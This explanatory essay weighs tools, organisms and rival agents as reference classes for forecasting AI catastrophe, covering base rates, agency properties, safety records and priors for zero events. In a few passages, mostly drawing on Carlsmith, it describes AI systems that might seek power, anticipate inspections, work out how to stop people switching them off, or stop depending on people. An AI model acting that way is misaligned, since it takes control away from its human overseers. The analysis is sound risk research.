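# Tools, organisms or rival agents: choosing a reference class for forecasting AI risk

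## What is a reference class, and why is AI hard to place in one?

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to estimate the probability of an outcome. Insurers use reference classes to price policies, and governments use them to budget for railways. A few researchers have tried using them to estimate how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe, where "advanced" means at least as capable as people across most intellectual work. There are no past cases of such AI, so *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses other records, including the history of inventions, the fate of animals after humans arrived, and the power of governments and corporations. These records contain very different amounts and kinds of disaster, so the estimate depends largely on which one the forecaster chooses.

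### Base rates

The base rate is the share of cases in a reference class in which the outcome of interest occurred. Each case is a trial, which might be one driver followed for a year, one invention, one introduced species or one war, depending on the class.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses car insurance to explain reference classes. An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city, and can refine the class by age or type of car. Suppose a 19-year-old lives in a town where 3% of drivers had an accident last year, while 12% of 19-year-old drivers nationwide had one. The driver belongs to both classes and both base rates are correct, but one is four times the other.

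A narrower class, such as only the 19-year-olds in that town, would resemble the driver more closely but give a much less reliable estimate of the risk. If there were 40 of them and two had accidents, the rate would be 5%, but one more accident would have made it 7.5%.

Insurers can tolerate some uncertainty about which reference class to use. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that for car accidents the choice of data might shift an estimate by something like 20%. The choice is much less clear in geopolitics. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro, an open question in 2015. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could count it as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion, each with its own set of past cases.

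### The reference class problem in philosophy

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Any individual has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. In Venn's made-up example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen and helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, so whether Madeira seems likely to help or harm him depends on which class we use.

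The two statistics can both be true, but knowing P(helped | English) and P(helped | consumptive) does not determine P(helped | English and consumptive). If consumptive Englishmen are a small enough part of both groups, Madeira could help any share of them, from none to all.

Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who identified probabilities with long-run frequencies, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible advice for the young driver. Reichenbach saw that the rule fails in John Smith's case, where two classes overlap, neither contains the other, and nobody has statistics for the overlap. His only remedy was to collect the missing statistics.

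Alan Hájek's 2007 paper "The reference class problem is your problem too" argues that the problem also affects the other main theories of probability, though many philosophers had seen it as a defect of Reichenbach's frequency theory in particular. On the classical account, a probability is a proportion of equally possible cases, and the answer changes with how one divides up the possibilities. On the propensity account, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, so one must decide which features belong to the set-up. Logical accounts make probability relative to evidence, so one must choose what evidence to include. Subjectivists treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and if they require those beliefs to respect known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. Some versions of these theories avoid the problem, such as a subjectivism that permits any consistent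 set of beliefs. Hájek called these "no-theory theories" because they don't make clear why anyone should be guided by the resulting numbers.

Hájek then split the problem in two. The first problem is what John Smith's probability really is, and Hájek thought it disappears once we accept that every probability is conditional. On this view, Smith has one probability given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, but no unconditional probability. The second problem is which of these probabilities Smith should act on, and Hájek conceded that it remains.

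A forecaster who says "my 10% is only a degree of belief" still faces the reference class problem, because this leaves open which objective considerations ought to constrain that belief. Devanesan makes this point in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) about medicine, where doctors must apply statistics from groups of patients to one person. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem when someone is predicting a great many individual cases at once, though they cannot solve it for any single case. An insurer predicts many cases, but someone forecasting the arrival of advanced AI has only one.

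### The outside view, and why it suited project costs

Psychologists complained that people ignore base rates. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. They used "the inside view" to mean forecasting from a causal account of the case itself, including its plans and scenarios, and "the outside view" to mean forecasting from the record of similar cases.

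Their illustration, known on the forum LessWrong as *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, dates from 1976. Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum about judgment and decision making. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to reach a complete draft, and the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall other teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. Kahneman asked whether the present team was better than those, and the expert rated it slightly below average. The team carried on and finished about eight years later. The expert had known how the other teams had fared all along, yet had written down an estimate in the same range as everyone else's.

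Kahneman later wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the outside view's accuracy in this instance was surely a fluke, so the anecdote is weak evidence for the method. His more general argument is that forecasters should start from a baseline and then adjust for what they know about the case. To guess a stranger's height, for example, one might start from the average for women in her city, then adjust for the fact that her son plays center on the school basketball team. This gets the forecaster into the right region if the reference class is properly chosen, but how to choose it is the problem the philosophers raised.

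Planners of large construction projects could satisfy that condition fairly well. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the method in three steps: find a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. For British road schemes, the class contained 172 completed projects. Costs overran by no more than 10% in 40% of them, and by no more than 32% in 80%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32% to the estimate.

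The first practical use of reference class forecasting, in October 2004, was a review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had a base cost of £255 million and had added about a quarter for contingencies, making roughly £320 million. The reviewers applied the figures for rail projects and got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. If they had classed the tram as a road project, they would have got about £293 million and £337 million, and the promoters' budget would have looked reasonable. A tram clearly belongs with rail projects, but some other schemes are harder to classify. British guidance treats a guided bus on wheels as a road project and adds 15% to the base cost for an even chance of staying within budget, but it treats a guided bus on tracks as rail and adds 40%.

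Several things made this method workable. Analysts had plenty of finished projects to draw on. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives 20 to 30 as the usual minimum to get started. Each project had a known final cost, which analysts could compare with its budget on one scale. They also ran statistical tests to check that projects grouped together carried similar risks. Flyvbjerg found no improvement in the accuracy of cost forecasts over 70 years, so old projects are still a fair guide to new ones.

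Flyvbjerg also admitted two weaknesses of the outside view, and both affect forecasts of AI catastrophe. It may miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the record, and the right class is harder to choose when a technology is new and unfamiliar. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) goes further on the second weakness, stating that the method does not apply where nuclear plant designs are radically different from one another.

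### Is AI just another case that feels unique?

People are bad judges of uniqueness, which is a reason to keep looking for a reference class for AI. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 information technology projects how far they agreed that their project was unique and so hard to compare with others. For 59 projects, the manager gave a score of seven or more out of ten. The researchers searched a database of 6,219 other projects and found a precedent for every one of the 59, in the same organisation or the same industry. One manager had given a ten to the installation of a standard software package that the company had already installed in nearly 1,000 other places, though never in the Czech Republic.

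This shows that believing a case is unique is weak evidence that it is. Some cases may still have no precedent, though, and the researchers could expose the managers' mistake only because there were thousands of ordinary cases to compare theirs with.

An example closer to AI comes from 2004, when a Swedish official needed to estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear plants, which no country had yet done on that scale. The official proposed using the cost overruns of roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a floor and raising the estimate as experience came in. This was a clever use of a class that didn't fit, but it relied on an inside-view judgment that taking apart nuclear plants is riskier than building roads. People who disagree about AI often disagree about a similar judgment, whether AI is more or less dangerous than the cases on record.

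Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class, while Freitas-Groff thinks AI fits loosely into several. Either way, AI, like John Smith, has several traits that each suggest a different class: it is a technology, it is software that can be copied, and it can pursue aims in the face of opposition. Statistics exist for technologies, for things that copy themselves and for opponents who plan, but not for anything that combines all three at the level of capability that worries people. Reichenbach's advice is to collect the missing statistics, which is unattractive when the outcome to be counted is a catastrophe.

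### Three candidate classes and four properties

Most comparisons use one of three broad classes. The tool class consists of past technologies, with their accidents, misuse and safety improvements. The intuition is that people design, sell and repair AI much as they do aircraft or boilers, so it should fail in similar ways. The organism class consists of species and pathogens that arrive, spread and affect those already present. The idea here is that anything able to multiply and use up shared resources can crowd others out without hostility. The rival-agent class consists of human groups, states and factions that compete, bargain and fight. It appeals to people who think a capable system with its own aims would pose the kind of problem an opponent does rather than the kind a faulty machine does.

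How far AI belongs with each depends largely on four properties, which together make up what people loosely call agency.

*Autonomy* is acting for long periods without a human directing each step. A space probe that steers itself for weeks has a lot of it, and a hammer has none.

*Goal-directedness* means choosing actions for their expected outcomes. Someone who takes an umbrella to stay dry is goal-directed. A river isn't, even though it always reaches the sea, because it doesn't choose its course based on where it will end up.

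*Replication* is making working copies of oneself that can be copied in turn. A computer worm replicates because it produces worms that produce more worms, whereas a photocopier only copies pages.

*Strategic adaptation* means changing one's behavior in anticipation of what opponents or overseers will do. A burglar who learns the guard's rounds and breaks in between them is adapting strategically, unlike a door that locks after three wrong codes, which only reacts.

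These properties don't always occur together, since the worm replicates without anticipating anybody and the burglar plans without replicating. A single label such as "agent" is therefore a poor guide to the right class, and two people who agree that AI is "agentic" can still base their forecasts on different records.

### Three outcomes

"Catastrophe" covers at least three things, and a base rate for one shouldn't be used for another. Mass death means a very large number of people die but others survive. Writers use different thresholds for it, so any figure needs its threshold stated. Human extinction means nobody survives. Loss of control is a lasting state in which AI systems, rather than people, determine what happens to important resources and institutions. It could happen without any deaths, and a pandemic designed with an AI system's help could kill millions while people remained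 in charge.

Human extinction is hard to forecast by counting past cases. It has never happened, so every reference class drawn from human history contains zero extinctions, and no one would be alive to observe it if it had. Forecasters have to work from other species, or from physical estimates of dangers that have not yet occurred.

Freitas-Groff treats extinction and control of resources as separate outcomes. One reference class consists of threats that people have seriously proposed as ways for humanity to end, such as asteroid impacts, supernovae and biological weapons. This class yields estimates of the chance of extinction, but not of how much AI might come to control, because something like an asteroid doesn't control resources. A low extinction estimate from this class is therefore no reassurance about who ends up in charge. For governments and corporations, Freitas-Groff can measure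 the share of resources they hold, but takes no extinction rate from them. Even that share is only a rough proxy for loss of control, since, as Freitas-Groff points out, AI could hold a large part of the world's resources in a way that left people better off.

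## Which agency properties do tools, organisms and rival agents have?

None of the three classes is high on all four properties. The table below gives a rough level for typical members of each class, with an example for each. All four properties vary by degree, so a forecaster could reasonably set some of the levels one step higher or lower.

| Class | Autonomy | Goal-directedness | Replication | Strategic adaptation |
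|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | None to moderate: a hammer, a landmine, an autopilot | Usually none: a landmine goes off under anyone | None: factories make landmines | None: a jammed shell keeps flying the same way |
| Organism | High: a rat alone on an island | None in a virus, some in a rat | High: a virus, a pair of rats | Low: rats avoid anything new |
| Rival agent | High: a state at war | High: a state fighting for territory | Low: about 20 years to a generation | High: a state that redesigns its drones to beat a defence |

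Most tools have at most some autonomy. Organisms live and multiply without anybody directing them, but they adapt to people mainly by selection over generations. Human rivals plan and anticipate, but they reproduce slowly and can't copy a trained adult.

### Tools

Even a tool as simple as a landmine has some autonomy. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, because the victim sets off the explosion and the person who laid the mine doesn't know whom it will hit or when. But a mine has no goal and can do only one thing, which is explode when someone's weight closes a switch, no matter who that person is.

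An autopilot makes small corrections for hours to hold a plane's height and heading, but a basic one only reacts to the gap between the height it measures and the height the pilot set. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) makes a similar distinction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He says a thermostat doesn't plan, but the Go-playing program AlphaGo and probably some self-driving cars do, because they choose actions using a model of the consequences. A few recent tools therefore belong well above "none" for goal-directedness.

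Tools don't change their behavior when an opponent learns how to beat them. After Russian forces began jamming the guidance of the Excalibur, an American-designed artillery shell, its hit rate fell over some months to below 10%, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments described in the Sun Journal. The shells couldn't adapt to the jamming, and Ukraine's military responded by no longer using them.

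### Organisms

Researchers released a single Norway rat on a rat-free island of 9.5 hectares and tried to catch it. The rat explored the island, swam 400 metres across open water to another island, and avoided capture for 18 weeks. Nobody fed or directed it, so its autonomy was high. It is harder to say how goal-directed a rat is, because rats seek food and shelter, but Carlsmith notes that the extent of planning behind much animal behavior is unclear. A virus has no goals and copies itself when it reaches a cell whose chemistry allows it.

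Rats and viruses both replicate well. Rats can breed within a few months of birth, and a few virus particles can multiply into a very large population within days.

Neither does much to anticipate its opponents. Norway rats are hard to poison because they are wary of anything new, but they would be just as wary of a trap or a harmless box. In the 1950s people got around this general caution with warfarin and similar poisons, which kill only days or weeks after treatment begins. *VKORC1 sequence variants associated with resistance to anticoagulant rodenticides in Irish populations* states that this delay made the poisons especially suitable for Norway rats.

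### Rival agents

A state at war chooses its own targets and revises its plans, so it is clearly autonomous and goal-directed. It also adapts strategically, as Russia has with the Geran, an attack drone of Iranian design. *From Shahed to Geran*, a report by the American think tank CSIS, describes a Geran found in November 2023 with a mobile phone modem taped to its tail. Ukrainian analysts thought the modem was meant to report the drone's position. If the signal stopped early, Russian operators could infer that air defences had shot the drone down there and send later drones around that spot. The report also describes jet engines that Russia fitted to the drones to outrun interceptors.

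Human rivals replicate poorly. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault 2012) takes a human generation to be about 20 years, and a newborn has none of its parents' training. An air force that loses a pilot has to train another from the beginning. Groups can grow faster by recruiting or conquering, but this takes adults from elsewhere and doesn't raise the total number of trained people.

### Adaptation by selection and by foresight

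Organisms and human rivals both overcome defences, organisms by selection and rivals by foresight. In selection, individuals vary by chance, the defence kills some more readily than others, and the survivors pass on whatever protected them. No individual has to understand the defence. A rival using foresight works out how the defence operates, or will operate, and changes their behaviour accordingly.

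Selection can make organisms resistant to a defence within years. Kennedy and Read (2017) report in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* that most samples of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from British hospitals were resistant to penicillin six years after the drug's introduction. People began using anticoagulant poisons against rodents in 1950, and *Adaptative evolution of the Vkorc1 gene in Mus musculus domesticus* dates the first detection of resistant brown rats to 1958. Manufacturers responded with a second generation of poisons in the 1970s and 1980s.

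Vaccines have lasted much longer. Smallpox never evolved a strain that could spread between vaccinated people, and most human vaccines still protect people decades after their introduction. Kennedy and Read attribute the difference to vaccines acting early, before the pathogen has multiplied, and provoking an immune response against many parts of it at once.

To see why this helps, suppose, with made-up numbers, that one bacterium in a million resists drug A, one in a million resists drug B, and the two kinds of resistance are independent. An infection of a billion bacteria contains about 1,000 that survive drug A. If the patient takes both drugs, the expected number of survivors falls to 0.001, so only about one such infection in a thousand contains a bacterium that resists both. Early treatment with a single drug gives the same odds, since an infection of only 1,000 bacteria also contains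 0.001 resistant ones on average.

The calculation assumes independence, which sometimes fails in nature. Fish farmers vaccinate salmon and trout against *Yersinia ruckeri*, a bacterium that normally has flagella, the whip-like tails bacteria swim with. In each of four separate lineages, a single mutation removed the flagella and let the bacterium evade several of the vaccine's lines of attack at once.

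*Yersinia* came upon this shared weakness by accident, but an opponent with foresight can look for one. Ten locks on a door protect well against thieves who try keys at random, but much less well against a thief who realises that one caretaker holds all ten keys.

Foresight is often faster too. According to the think tank CEPA, Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the research organisation CNA, concluded that Russia and Ukraine were producing new drones and new defences against them every two weeks to three months. Russia, for example, repeatedly added elements to the satellite antenna on its Geran drone, and an antenna with more elements can resist jamming from more directions. The Geran's antenna had four elements in mid-2023, eight by January 2025 and sixteen by that March.

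Humans still use a lot of trial and error. CSIS describes Russian engineers testing modifications in combat and discarding many of them, including a Starlink satellite terminal found on one drone in 2024. The engineers also make mistakes. Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Geran drones rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May, and what appears to be a Russian technical report blamed an antenna layout that placed two four-element units side by side and recommended a ring instead. The engineers could diagnose the fault and redesign the part, whereas a lineage of bacteria can't adapt until a suitable mutation occurs.

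The gap in speed is smaller in some other comparisons. Perreault compared 573 rates of change in human artefacts, such as arrowheads, pots and houses, with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. Over one year, a typical artefact's dimensions changed by about 2.2% and a typical animal's by 1.4%. Over a thousand years, the figures were about 42% and 6%. Many of these artefacts weren't made to beat an opponent, so the study is weak evidence about wartime engineering, but it shows that human culture isn't fast by default. Selection can also be very fast when generations are short, as when HIV evolves resistance to a drug inside a single patient.

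Organisms and rival agents differ more dependably in when they can begin to adapt. A resistant rat may exist by luck before anyone lays poison, but its descendants take over only once the poison is killing the others. So a defence against rats usually works for a while and then declines gradually, and defenders can measure the decline. A rival that plans can prepare before the defence is in use and hold its countermeasure back until it matters, so the defence may first fail when it is most needed. A long record of success is therefore stronger evidence for a defence against rats than for one against a rival that could have been waiting.

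Resistance can also put an organism at a disadvantage, which slows the spread of the trait. Since 1996 farmers have grown crops engineered to produce insect-killing proteins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, and some pests have evolved resistance. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* (Carrière and Tabashnik, 2023) links delays in the evolution of resistance to cases where resistant insects do worse than others when the toxin is absent. A human opponent can often avoid this disadvantage by using a countermeasure only when it is needed, whereas an organism can't put aside an inherited trait.

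### Cases that cross the classes

A computer worm is a tool in that somebody wrote it, but it replicates and spreads without direction, much as an organism does. Carlsmith considers pathogens and computer viruses closer analogies to power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, but says they still lack the relevant agency and intelligence. An important difference from pathogens is that an ordinary worm's copies are normally identical, so selection has very little variation to act on. When a worm gets past a new defence, its author has usually released a new version. The worm alone fits the organism class fairly well, but the worm and its author together are a rival agent with a tool that replicates.

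Corporations are harder to place. Carlsmith counts them as human because people make up their central parts, and says that human abilities limit them and human values guide them. Freitas-Groff sees a reason to use them as a reference class for AI, since an organisation is in some sense superintelligent compared with one person. But he finds it unclear how to separate what belongs to an organisation from what belongs to its members. A corporation is easier to replicate than a state but harder to replicate than a worm. A restaurant chain can copy its menu, floor plan and manuals exactly, but it has to find and train new staff for every branch.

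An army of conscripts looks like a single rival to its enemy and like a tool to its commander, though many of the conscripts don't want to be there. The army can be highly goal-directed as a whole and still dissolve when its members desert. Economists study relationships like the one between commander and conscripts in principal-agent theory, where a principal delegates tasks to an agent whose incentives and information differ from the principal's. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to AI, with humans as the principals and algorithmic systems as the agents.

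The parts of a system can also be less goal-directed than the whole. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's planning with several programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of these programs needs to have the goal of raising the company's earnings, but together they make and carry out plans to do so. A forecaster who asks how goal-directed "the AI" is must therefore specify whether they mean one program, many copies of it, or a whole arrangement of programs and people.

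### Other accounts of agency

*The AI Agent Index* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have no widely accepted definition of an AI agent. Other published accounts divide up agency differently.

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. Agentic planning, which is close to goal-directedness, means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness requires that model to be broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. A system with strategic awareness could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people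 from turning it off.

Strategic awareness differs from strategic adaptation, as AlphaGo shows. AlphaGo anticipates its opponent's replies, so it adapts strategically within the game, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith's account would add breadth of understanding and level of capability to the four properties and leave out replication. It doesn't require much autonomy, since a system that only answers questions can count as a planner. Of the three classes, only rival agents clearly have both agentic planning and strategic awareness, so a forecaster who relied on Carlsmith's list would turn mostly to the record of human conflict.

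Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. In their example, someone doing a literature review with a search engine has to choose the queries, read the papers and write up the results, while a more agentic system would need only the topic.

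They say autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, which is how far a system's actions affect the world without a human in between. They prefer to keep autonomy separate from agency, because many factory robots work for long periods without an operator but do only what their makers intended, within the factory. The landmine is similar. Their list would therefore divide autonomy and goal-directedness more finely, but it omits replication and anticipating opponents. It fits rats and states awkwardly, but that isn't a fault, because they intended it only for algorithmic systems.

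*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Goal complexity combines goal-directedness with planning. A system that pursues one goal fairly directly gets the lowest grade above zero, and systems that break a goal into subgoals and balance them get higher grades. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do.

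Efficacy, the ability to affect the surroundings, is probably the most useful addition to the four properties in the table. None of them captures it, and a forecaster would need it to estimate the size of a possible disaster. It depends on how much a system can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, physical, or reachable only through people. AlphaGo and a Waymo self-driving car have similar scores for autonomy, 3 and 4, but AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy and the car scores 4, because AlphaGo moves stones on a simulated board while the car drives through traffic. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the same underlying model can have a very different profile once someone gives it new tools or puts it in a new setting.

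All three accounts leave out replication. This omission makes sense for describing or regulating a particular AI system, but it matters when choosing a reference class. Replication is the main property that AI might share with invasive species and pathogens, so someone who used only these accounts would have little reason to look at the record of organisms.

### Features that no class covers

AI also has features that appear in the three classes only in part, or only in things that don't plan.

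Artificial systems can pass on learned skills by exact copying. Carlsmith observes that people can edit and duplicate such systems much more easily than brains. A hospital that loses a surgeon may wait years for a replacement, but a company with a trained model can start another copy as soon as it has a free computer. Viruses multiply quickly but don't pass on anything learned, while humans pass on what they have learned slowly and imperfectly. The record of human conflict therefore includes no opponent that could make a thousand copies of an expert overnight.

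Exact copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one should fool the rest, at least until some of them learn something different. Kennedy and Read's explanation of drug resistance depends on selection acting on variation, and identical copies have none. A group of identical AI systems would therefore have to overcome a defence through learning, foresight or new versions from its developers.

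With AI, the people at risk also build the system. Some writers compare humanity's position with that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith replies that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI. This control is an advantage, though Carlsmith leaves open whether it will be good enough. People also design tools such as aircraft and boilers, but aircraft don't anticipate inspections, as an AI system might. Breeders have shaped dogs, and governments have trained and armed foreign allies who later turned on them, but neither designed the other party from the beginning. Base rates from human wars could overstate the danger from AI, because no state designs its enemy and tests it before the war.

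AI also depends on people, who run its hardware and currently provide or oversee the chips, electricity, cooling and repairs it needs. A rat finds its own food, and a state at war usually has its own farms and factories. Viruses depend on their hosts too, but a host can't simply switch off the cells that a virus is using.

A system with its own aims that needed people to keep its hardware running would have a reason not to kill them all, but it could still try to control what they did. This protection could weaken over time. Carlsmith warns that in a more automated economy, power-seeking systems might be able to rely on automated infrastructure instead of people.

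## What does the safety record of technologies predict for AI?

Of the three classes, tools have the most detailed safety record, and parts of it show large improvements. In "Airline safety: Still getting better?", Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) compared passenger deaths with passenger boardings worldwide. They found one death for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, one for every 2.7 million in 1998–2007 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk therefore fell by a factor of about 39 in half a century.

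If AI belongs in the same reference class as aircraft, its accident rate will fall over time. But this only follows if whatever made flying safer would also work on AI.

### How accidents made technologies safer

The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers made changes to address the causes they could think of, and flights resumed in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples. Investigators then put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights. The cabin wall split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, and the cause of the crashes was found to be metal fatigue. De Havilland redesigned the fuselage, and other manufacturers used the findings.

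Learning from accidents has roughly four steps. A fault causes a failure that society survives, investigators find the cause, designers and regulators make changes, and tests and further use show whether the changes worked. In early 1954 the engineers made changes without first finding the cause, and the second crash showed that they had guessed wrong.

An industry can learn from failures that aren't fatal. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes and close calls to a program run by NASA, which removes names before it shares the reports.

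Companies also need a reason to make safety improvements. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) lists American industries that once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. Customers couldn't easily judge how safe a product was, so others bore the harm caused by careless firms until regulation made those firms responsible for it. Narayanan and Kapoor see self-driving cars as a recent success, since the cautious Waymo is ahead while Cruise lost its license after expanding more aggressively. They see social media as a failure, partly because harm is much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than to a car.

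### Nuclear power

Nuclear power has had few accidents, but some were severe. Commercial reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and had three major accidents: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011). That is one per 6,700 reactor-years, or about one every 15 years with some 440 reactors running. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so a forecaster who counts damaged reactors rather than accidents gets five events, or one per 4,000 reactor-years.

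The accident count is weak evidence that nuclear power has become safer. Two of the three accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years and only one in the 16,000 since, an apparent eightfold drop in the rate. But if the rate had never changed and the accidents had fallen at random, at least two would have landed in the first fifth of the record about 10% of the time. Splitting the record just after Chernobyl also makes the later period look safer. Engineers do have good inside-view reasons to think reactors are safer now.

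The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows how an industry can fail to learn from a warning. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control panel light went out when the valve received the signal to close, even though it was still open, so the operators thought it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators made a similar mistake, but that reactor was running at low power and they noticed in time. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos about the incident, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The industry set up an institute later that year to circulate such lessons.

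*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method from safety engineering to AI. The method models people and machines together as a control structure and attributes accidents to a loss of control within it. A loss of control in this sense can be brief and need not involve AI. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, lost control of a reactor for some hours because they were acting on false feedback.

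### Deliberate use

Unlike aircraft and reactors, which mostly kill people when they fail, weapons kill people when used as intended. The United States dropped two nuclear bombs on Japan in August 1945, killing more than 100,000 people, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since.

Engineers have made nuclear weapons much less likely to explode by accident. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from detonating. Designers have since added several independent barriers to accidental detonation.

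Such barriers do not stop a government from firing a weapon on purpose, perhaps because of a mistaken belief. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships were dropping practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine. Its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

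These near misses suggest that the absence of nuclear war since 1945 owes something to luck, but they also show people acting as a safeguard when the equipment or the situation misled them. To convert the near misses into a probability of war, a forecaster has to estimate, for example, how likely another officer in Petrov's place would have been to report the alarm as a real attack.

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so their leaders' decades of restraint are poor evidence about a dangerous AI capability that millions of people could use. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that states raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, whose accidents mostly hurt the country that runs them. They consider power stations the better analogy for accidents with civilian AI, and they exclude military AI from their analysis.

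### Estimating a risk from zero events

No technology has caused human extinction, so the base rate is zero however many technologies we count. This doesn't show that the risk from AI is zero, just as ten safe flights don't show that a plane can't crash.

A standard remedy is to start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible values of the risk, and update it on the record. The usual choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution, where a and b act like counts of imaginary events and non-events seen before the record began. After n trials with no events, the mean estimate of the risk in the next trial is a/(a + b + n).

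With the common default prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), the estimated chance that the next invention causes an extinction is 1/(2n + 2) after n inventions without one. That is 1/22, or 4.5%, after ten inventions and 1/202, or 0.5%, after 100.

Other priors lead to different estimates from the same record. Beta(1, 1) treats every value of the risk as equally likely, while Beta(0.05, 0.95) starts from an expected risk of 5%.

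| Prior | 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Beta(0.05, 0.95) | 0.45% | 0.05% | 0.005% |

A clean record never removes the prior's influence on the estimate. The numerator of the formula is a, which comes entirely from the prior and would increase only if an extinction occurred. A clean record increases only the denominator, so someone who starts with a = 0.5 will have an estimate about ten times that of someone who starts with a = 0.05, however long the record gets.

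We can avoid choosing a prior by calculating the risk at which such a clean record would be only 1% likely. If the risk per trial is p, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives p = 1 − 0.01^(1/n), which is 37% for n = 10 and 4.5% for n = 100. These are upper limits rather than best guesses, and they depend on the 1% threshold, which is also a choice. A 5% threshold lowers the limit for ten trials to 26%.

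Both methods depend on what counts as a trial. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's *Economic Transformations* (2005) lists 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants onwards. With the default prior, 24 trials give a probability of 2%. The United States has issued more than 12 million patents, and counting each as a trial gives a probability of less than one in 24 million. Most patents are for things like hinges and packaging that nobody thinks could end humanity, so they shouldn't reassure anyone about AI. Freitas-Groff instead counts inventions that people feared might be catastrophic, which leaves far fewer trials.

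Splitting a safety record into shorter periods adds trials but little reassurance. Suppose we count the roughly 80 years since 1945 as 80 trials of whether nuclear weapons cause extinction. The default prior then gives a 0.6% chance of extinction per year, or about 29% over the next 80 years if each safe year lowers the estimate. Treating the whole period as one trial gives 25%, so the two methods nearly agree over the same length of time. Both 80-year figures are very high mainly because this prior gives extinction a high probability before we count any evidence, and the calculation uses almost no information specific to nuclear weapons.

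### Why nobody could have recorded an extinction

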